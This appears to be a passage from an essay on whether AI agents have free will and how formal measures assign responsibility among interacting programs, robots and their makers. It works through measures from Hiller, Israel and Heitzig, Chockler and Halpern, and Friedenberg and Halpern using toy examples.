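The boundary of an agent is hardest to draw when many copies of one model work together. The agent could be each running copy, the whole team, or the company that runs the copies. List's account at least rules out the model's stored file, because he thinks only a running system can have free will. He also thinks that some organised groups, such as firms, are agents in their own right. Chai and Railton agree that a group of agents can itself be an agent.

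Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, proposes applying the intentional stance to the collective and seeing whether this helps to predict it, but he has no satisfactory formal answer yet. A comment on the post offers a small model in which the parts are agents but the whole isn't. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Tossing can make sense for each player if it believes the other will beat it whenever it picks heads or tails. But no goal for the pair could make two coin tosses the single best plan, because the tosses randomly produce one of four results, and choosing the best of those directly would be at least as good.

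Kenton and colleagues run into the same issue inside a single learning system. In a common design, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. Their method finds two agents in a detailed model of this system and one in a coarser model. Both descriptions are accurate, but treating only the critic as an agent would be a mistake. The critic aims only to make accurate estimates, so an observer who looked at it alone might conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, when the two parts together clearly are. A team of copies could mislead an observer in the same way if one copy only made forecasts and another only carried out orders.

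Agents can share a goal without being a team. The causal method merges a person and a robot with exactly the same goal into a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a flaw to fix. The two delivery robots outside Moscow presumably shared their maker's goals, but they got stuck because neither knew what the other would do. Copies of one program may make the same choices without responding to each other.

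The modeller can test whether robots act as a team by changing how it treats one of them. Suppose it meets 20 robots from one fleet, once each, and insists on going first when it meets the first one. If the next robots yield more often, they probably share a memory or a dispatcher, and the modeller should treat the fleet as one agent that it will meet many times. Insisting on turns is then worth trying if the chance of a response is above 0.13, as with a single robot that it meets 20 times. If each robot remembers only its own meetings, the modeller gains nothing by teaching it, and the threshold for entering is 0.6 every time. If no robot changes until the next software update, the maker is the agent that adapts, and an agreement between the two companies would be more useful than anything the modeller could do at the passage.

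The payoffs to use also depend on whether the agent is the individual robot or its fleet. A robot that enters and gets −10 looks irrational when considered alone, but it may benefit its fleet by delaying the modeller while another robot collects a delivery worth 30.

### Do language-model agents choose freely?

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that some existing systems pass a test much like List's. He considers agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and a way of carrying out plans. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them into steps and adjusts its tactics in response to what happens. Martela concludes that these agents have "functional free will", because to understand and predict them, observers have to assume they meet List's three conditions.

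Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* bases its claim on Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the abilities of present unmanned aircraft. It applies the conclusion broadly to current agents built on language models. An invented drone can only illustrate the argument, so the evidence has to come from systems like Voyager.

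Martela has a strong case for attributing goals to Voyager. Nobody could predict its next hour from billions of numerical weights, but an observer who knows what it is trying to build can predict a good deal. The case for attributing alternatives to it is weaker. Once the observer has used Voyager's goals and beliefs to predict that it will look for iron, adding that it could have done something else doesn't improve the prediction. List would reply that the idea of choosing for a reason already includes having alternatives. This is the disputed third premise of his argument about people. He agrees with much of Martela's approach, but he offers a way of assessing AI systems and doesn't claim that current ones have free will. He also dislikes the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will.

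Another objection is that language models may lack stable beliefs. A model can give different answers to the same question when the wording changes, which suggests that it is only producing likely text. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs may help a model predict text, so training could produce them. They regard whether it has as largely an empirical question. A modeller mainly needs to know whether the agent's choice depends on wording, and it can check this by describing the same passage to the agent in ten different ways. If the agent yields in some versions and enters in others, its supposed goals are a poor guide to q.

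*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List's framework, which allows a system to have free will without conscious experience. Whether or not free will requires consciousness, the modeller can leave consciousness aside, since a robot without experiences can still learn to take turns.

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, argues for a narrower idea of an agent, as something that things can be "up to". She questions whether language models are agents in this sense, and if so, of what kind. List quotes a related view from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks that AI systems don't act on their own but in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage. Nyholm's view fits a chatbot that answers one request at a time better than an agent that works alone for hours, but it is a useful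 warning even for the second. If a courier company has told its agent never to give way, the agent may understand the modeller's offer and still refuse it, and the modeller's maker will have to take the offer to the company.

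## Responsibility when other agents are free to choose

If two robots clash in the passage, someone will ask who was responsible. The maker of the robot that was modelling the other may point out that the other robot had yielded in 95 of its last 100 meetings. Whether this counts as an excuse depends on whether the judge allows the first robot to assign a probability to the other's choice.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig describe a simpler case. Two programs in one system can each run a costly test for a fault. The first program decides before the second, but the second can't tell what the first did. The system misses the fault only if both programs skip the test.

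Suppose the first program expects the second to test with probability 0.95. Skipping its own test then adds only 0.05 to the probability of a missed fault. If a missed fault is 10 times as bad as running a test, skipping is on average half as bad as testing, so the first program should skip. But the second program may expect the same of the first and skip too. The system is then certain to miss the fault, yet each maker can say that its program added only 0.05 to the probability.

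Now suppose the second program's choice is ambiguous, so the judge has no probabilities for whether it tests or skips. If it tests, the first program's skipping adds nothing. If it skips, the first program's skipping adds 1, because a test by the first program would have found the fault. The judge can't average these two scenarios without probabilities. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig use the scenario in which the first program's skipping makes the most difference, so its contribution is 1.

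### Why expectations don't count as an excuse

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig want to block such excuses, which *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* calls "dodging". They also think that the probabilities of other agents' choices are extremely hard to assess objectively.

Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, describe a firing squad ordered to shoot an innocent prisoner. Suppose there are ten soldiers, one shot is enough to kill, and a soldier thinks that each of the other nine will independently fire with probability 0.9. The chance that none of them fires is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so this soldier's shot adds only a billionth to the probability of death. All ten soldiers can use this as an excuse, but Hiller and Heitzig still hold each of them responsible.

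The firing squad example is persuasive, but our reaction may come from a rule against shooting innocent people, whatever the others do, rather than from ambiguity. Suppose the soldier can see that the others have already fired and can't have missed. His shot then makes no difference in any scenario, so his contribution is 0, yet many people would still blame him for firing at an innocent man. No similar rule forbids skipping a test that a reliable colleague is about to run.

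### From a decision tree to a score

The framework starts from a decision tree with choices, chance events and ambiguous events, and marks some of the outcomes as undesirable. The judge picks a group of agents, which may have only one member, and looks at each point v where a member made a choice. Two further definitions are needed:

- A strategy σ fixes what the group's members do from v onwards. It must pick the same option at points that the agent can't tell apart.
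- A scenario ζ fixes everything else that has no probability: which of the indistinguishable points the agent is really at, what outside agents will do, and how ambiguous events turn out.

Once σ and ζ are fixed, only chance events remain uncertain, so the judge can calculate the probability of an undesirable outcome, ℓ(v, σ, ζ). An agent's contribution is the amount by which its action a increased this probability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig compare three ways to measure the increase. In each formula, v_a is the point that action a leads to.

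The first measure uses the likelihood that is already guaranteed, meaning the lowest value that any strategy and scenario could still produce:

γ(v) = min over σ and ζ of ℓ(v, σ, ζ)

r_like(a) = γ(v_a) − γ(v).

On this measure, the first program scores 0 for skipping, because the second program may still test. The second program scores 1 for skipping if the first skipped and 0 if the first tested, so its score depends on something it could not have known.

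The second measure, risk-taking, finds the best the group could do in each scenario and asks how far the action fell short of it:

ω(v, ζ) = min over σ of ℓ(v, σ, ζ)

r_risk(a) = max over ζ of [ω(v_a, ζ) − ω(v, ζ)].

On this measure, skipping scores 1 and testing scores 0 for either program judged alone.

The third measure, negligence, subtracts the risk that the agent couldn't avoid:

r_negl(a) = r_risk(a) − min over b of r_risk(b),

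where b ranges over all the agent's options. In the testing case this changes nothing, since testing carries no risk. It does matter to a driverless car that comes upon a deer. Suppose swerving avoids a crash with probability 0.4, while driving straight on avoids one only if the deer moves, which is ambiguous. If the deer is going to move, swerving adds 0.6 to the probability of a crash. If it is going to stay, driving on makes a crash certain when swerving would have left the probability at 0.6, so driving on adds 0.4. The risk scores are 0.6 for swerving and 0.4 for driving on, and the negligence scores are 0.2 and 0.

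To get a group's responsibility for an outcome, the judge combines the contributions r₁ to rₙ that its members made on the way there:

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

For example, suppose an operator ignores a machine's warning twice, each time with a 90% chance of permanent damage, and then repairs the machine. The first decision contributes 0.9, the second adds 0.9 of the remaining 0.1, and the repair adds nothing, so the total is 0.99. A sum would exceed 1. An average would let an agent lower its score by adding a minor offence to a serious one, since 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig prove that the product formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the result is linear in each contribution, it doesn't matter who made a contribution or when, a contribution of 0 changes nothing, and a contribution of 1 always gives a total of 1.

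When the judge treats the two programs as one group, the first program's skipping counts for 0, because the group could still have avoided the fault through the second program. The second program's skipping counts for 1, so the pair's total is 1. The paper lists 0 for both programs, but it shows the calculation only for the first, and its formulas give the second 1. Each program judged alone also scores 1 for risk-taking, so the framework doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them.

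### Axioms that conflict

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig test the measures against axioms, which are conditions that a good measure should meet. Three of them look hard to reject:

1. If an action certainly leads to a good outcome and every alternative certainly leads to a bad one, its contribution is 0.
2. If an action certainly leads to a bad outcome and every alternative certainly leads to a good one, its contribution is 1.
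3. The same action gets the same score at points that the agent can't tell apart.

No measure can satisfy all three axioms. Suppose two driverless cars approach each other on a two-lane road. They pass safely if both move to their own right or both to their own left, and otherwise they crash. The second car can't see which way the first has chosen. If the first has gone right, then going right is the second car's only safe option, so the second car scores 0 by the first axiom. If the first has gone left, going right causes the crash, so the second car scores 1 by the second axiom. But the second car can't tell these situations apart, so by the third axiom the two scores must be equal.

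The measure based on guaranteed likelihood satisfies the first two axioms and violates the third. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig think the third should be kept, because an agent's responsibility shouldn't depend on facts it doesn't know. This seems right, but keeping the third axiom means accepting one of two unwelcome results. The risk-taking measure gives the second car a score of 1 whichever way it turns, so it can't avoid responsibility. The negligence measure gives it 0 either way and also gives the first car 0, so nobody is responsible for a crash that the cars could have avoided.

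There are two final measures, one for each choice, and both use the product formula. Under the first, which combines risk-taking scores, every avoidable bad outcome in a tree without chance or ambiguous events has at least one individual responsible for it. Under the second, which combines negligence scores, every group has some strategy that keeps its responsibility at 0.

At the passage, whether the measures agree depends on what counts as a bad outcome. If only a clash is bad, entering scores 1 and waiting scores 0 on both measures. If both robots carry urgent medicine, a blocked passage is also bad, and the robots are in the same position as the cars. Both options then score 1 for risk-taking and 0 for negligence.

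### Relying on a dependable partner

Under either measure, the first program is fully responsible for skipping, with a score of 1, whether the second has run 999 of its last 1,000 tests or only one. The first program also scores 1 if the second does test and finds the fault.

Hiller and Heitzig defend scores that don't depend on the actual outcome by appealing to moral luck. If an agent takes a risk, events beyond its control shouldn't make it more or less responsible. This is a good reason to ignore what the second program actually did, but a weaker reason to ignore its record, which the first program could have consulted before it chose.

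A better defence is that a record can become misleading once both sides rely on it. For example, both programs may skip testing because each expects the other to do it. But a program that knows its partner does the same calculation has no good grounds for the figure of 0.95. A judge who accepted only well-founded expectations could reject the excuse in that case and still accept it from a program whose partner always decides independently.

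By design, the framework's scores also leave out duties and everything else outside the tree. Suppose the second program's maker had agreed in writing that the program would run every test. Most people would then blame the second program's side for a missed fault, but each program would still score 1 when judged alone.

The score also depends on whether the partner counts as an agent. If a scanner that works 95% of the time replaces the second program, its result is a chance event, and skipping the test scores only 0.05. If an equally reliable agent replaces the program instead, skipping scores 1, which is 20 times higher. This is a problem because it can be hard to tell from a machine's behaviour whether it is an agent.

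The order of events can have the same effect. Suppose the scanner runs before the program decides, and the program can't see whether it worked. The formulas then treat the scanner's result as part of the scenario, so skipping scores 1 again. It is hard to see why a chance event should be weighted by its probability if it hasn't happened yet, but assumed to have its worst outcome if it has already happened unseen.

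*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* lets a modeller include probabilities of this kind as long as they aren't attached to an agent. A judge could therefore model a dependable partner's choice as a chance event. That would protect agents that relied on good evidence, but it would also allow the excuse the framework was meant to exclude.

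### Paying for the same test twice

A program that aims to keep its own score at 0 has to run the test, whatever it expects its partner to do. If ten programs with this aim could each run the test, all ten would, although one would be enough. At the passage, a robot with the same aim would always wait if only a clash counts as bad. With q at 0.95, entering is worth 9 and waiting is worth 2, so the robot would give up 7 per meeting. Two such robots would both wait and block the passage.

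Duplicate testing is sometimes worthwhile. If the second program tests with probability 0.95, a test by the first prevents 0.05 missed faults on average. If each test costs 1, the first program's test is worthwhile when a missed fault costs more than 20. The rule "always test" is therefore sensible for an aircraft's brakes but wasteful for the spelling on a menu. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig mention redundancy as one use for their scores, but a maker can't decide how much redundancy to include from the scores alone, since they don't include the cost of a test.

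A maker that runs both programs can avoid the waste by judging them as a group. If the first program skips and the second tests, the pair's score is 0. Two makers could instead share a log that shows the second program whether the first has tested. The first program then tests, the second sees this and skips, and each scores 0 even when judged alone. If the log is reliable, no one needs to estimate a probability.

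### Judging by causes or by beliefs

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from what actually caused the outcome. An action that wasn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this action alone. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

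When both programs skip the test, a test by either would have found the fault, so each program's degree of responsibility is 1. If only the first skips it, the system finds the fault and neither program is responsible for missing it. This matches how people often talk after an accident, but it treats two equally careless programs differently if only one of them had a partner that ran the test.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given its beliefs before it acted. They imagine ten marksmen who all fire at a prisoner, though only one has live bullets and none knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

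Their definition of blame also gives a less absurd result for the squad in which every bullet is live. If all the shots arrive together and m other soldiers fire, a soldier's degree of responsibility is 1/(m + 1). If each of the others has a 0.9 chance of firing, the soldier's expected responsibility is about 0.11, rather than a billionth. But the first program's blame is only 0.05, because it expected its skipping to matter 5% of the time.

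Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, rely on beliefs more directly and also take account of cost. They compare what the agent did with each alternative. If δ is how much more likely the agent thought its action made the bad outcome, the degree of blameworthiness relative to an alternative is

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N,

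and the agent's overall degree is the highest of these. N is larger than the cost of the most expensive option, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. We don't usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person, even if doing so would certainly have worked. With N at 10 and a test costing 1, the first program's blameworthiness is 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045.

| Measure of the first program's responsibility | Both skip | Only the first skips |
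|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking or negligence | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility based on actual causes | 1 | 0 |
| Blame as expected responsibility | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blameworthiness based on beliefs and cost | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The last two measures don't penalise a program for relying on a good partner, but they can also favour wishful thinking. One safeguard is to calculate blame from the beliefs the agent should have had. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) point out in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that we still blame a drunk driver who sincerely believed it was safe to drive. If the first program should have realised that its partner would make the same calculation and skip, δ rises to 1 and the first program's blameworthiness rises to 0.9.

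Reasonable beliefs aren't always enough to determine responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that at least 10 others will overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. Every fisherman's belief was correct, and each one's blameworthiness is close to 0. Measuring responsibility by risk-taking would give each of them 1, because there is a scenario in which exactly nine others overfish and his own overfishing kills off the fish.

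They first work out how blameworthy the group is. They compare how likely the bad outcome was with how likely it would have been if the group had coordinated, and reduce the result according to how burdensome coordinating would have been. A group of fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines is therefore much more blameworthy than a group who share no language. They then divide the blame among the members using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages how much each member adds to every possible subgroup.

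Suppose an observer expected both programs to skip testing, and either could have prevented the missed fault by running a test at a cost of 1. With N at 10, the pair's blameworthiness is 0.9, and each program's is also 0.9 when treated as a group of one. A program adds 0.9 if it is counted first and 0 if it is counted second, so each gets the average, 0.45.

But the result depends on whose beliefs the judge uses. If the judge uses the first program's beliefs, which gave a missed fault only a 5% chance, the pair's blameworthiness can't exceed 0.05, however easily the two could have coordinated. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee member votes against a bill that everyone wants to pass. Her degree of blameworthiness is about 0.073 if she thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting for the bill, and about 0.125 if she thought the chance was 40%. She could have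 done the same things at the same cost in both cases, but the more optimistic belief makes her about 40% less blameworthy.

It may be best to accept an agent's expectation about others as an excuse only if the agent had good evidence for it and had taken into account the others' reasons to rely on that agent. This would excuse a program that had a dependable partner, but not two programs that each left the work to the other. The fishermen's case would still need a measure of group responsibility, because their expectations were well founded and the harm came from their failure to coordinate.

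### Why free choice is not enough

None of these scores shows that a program deserves moral blame. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig note that work on responsibility generally assumes that all the agents choose freely and are capable of moral reasoning. On List's account, a machine could choose freely without being capable of moral reasoning.

List treats whether a system has free will as a question about how best to explain what it does, and moral responsibility as a normative matter. Great apes plausibly have goals, alternatives and control over their actions, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. A testing program could likewise weigh the cost of a test against a loss of 10 and freely choose whether to run it, yet be unable to consider that a missed fault could injure someone or that letting this happen would be wrong.

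It is less clear whether a language model that can discuss injuries and duties at length can be morally responsible. List thinks that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility, but his three conditions for free will don't determine when. Showing that a machine adapts its behaviour to its goals wouldn't be enough either, since apes do that too and aren't usually held morally responsible.

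If the programs can't bear moral responsibility, the judge should extend the tree to include the makers, who decided whether their programs could skip tests. Each maker may then plead that it expected the other's program to be thorough, so the dispute about excuses starts again between the companies. List thinks that firms can be agents with free will, and cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that they are also morally responsible. If the judge leaves the makers out, the formulas will still give the programs a score of 1, but they won't assign any responsibility for the missed fault to anyone who can be held to account.
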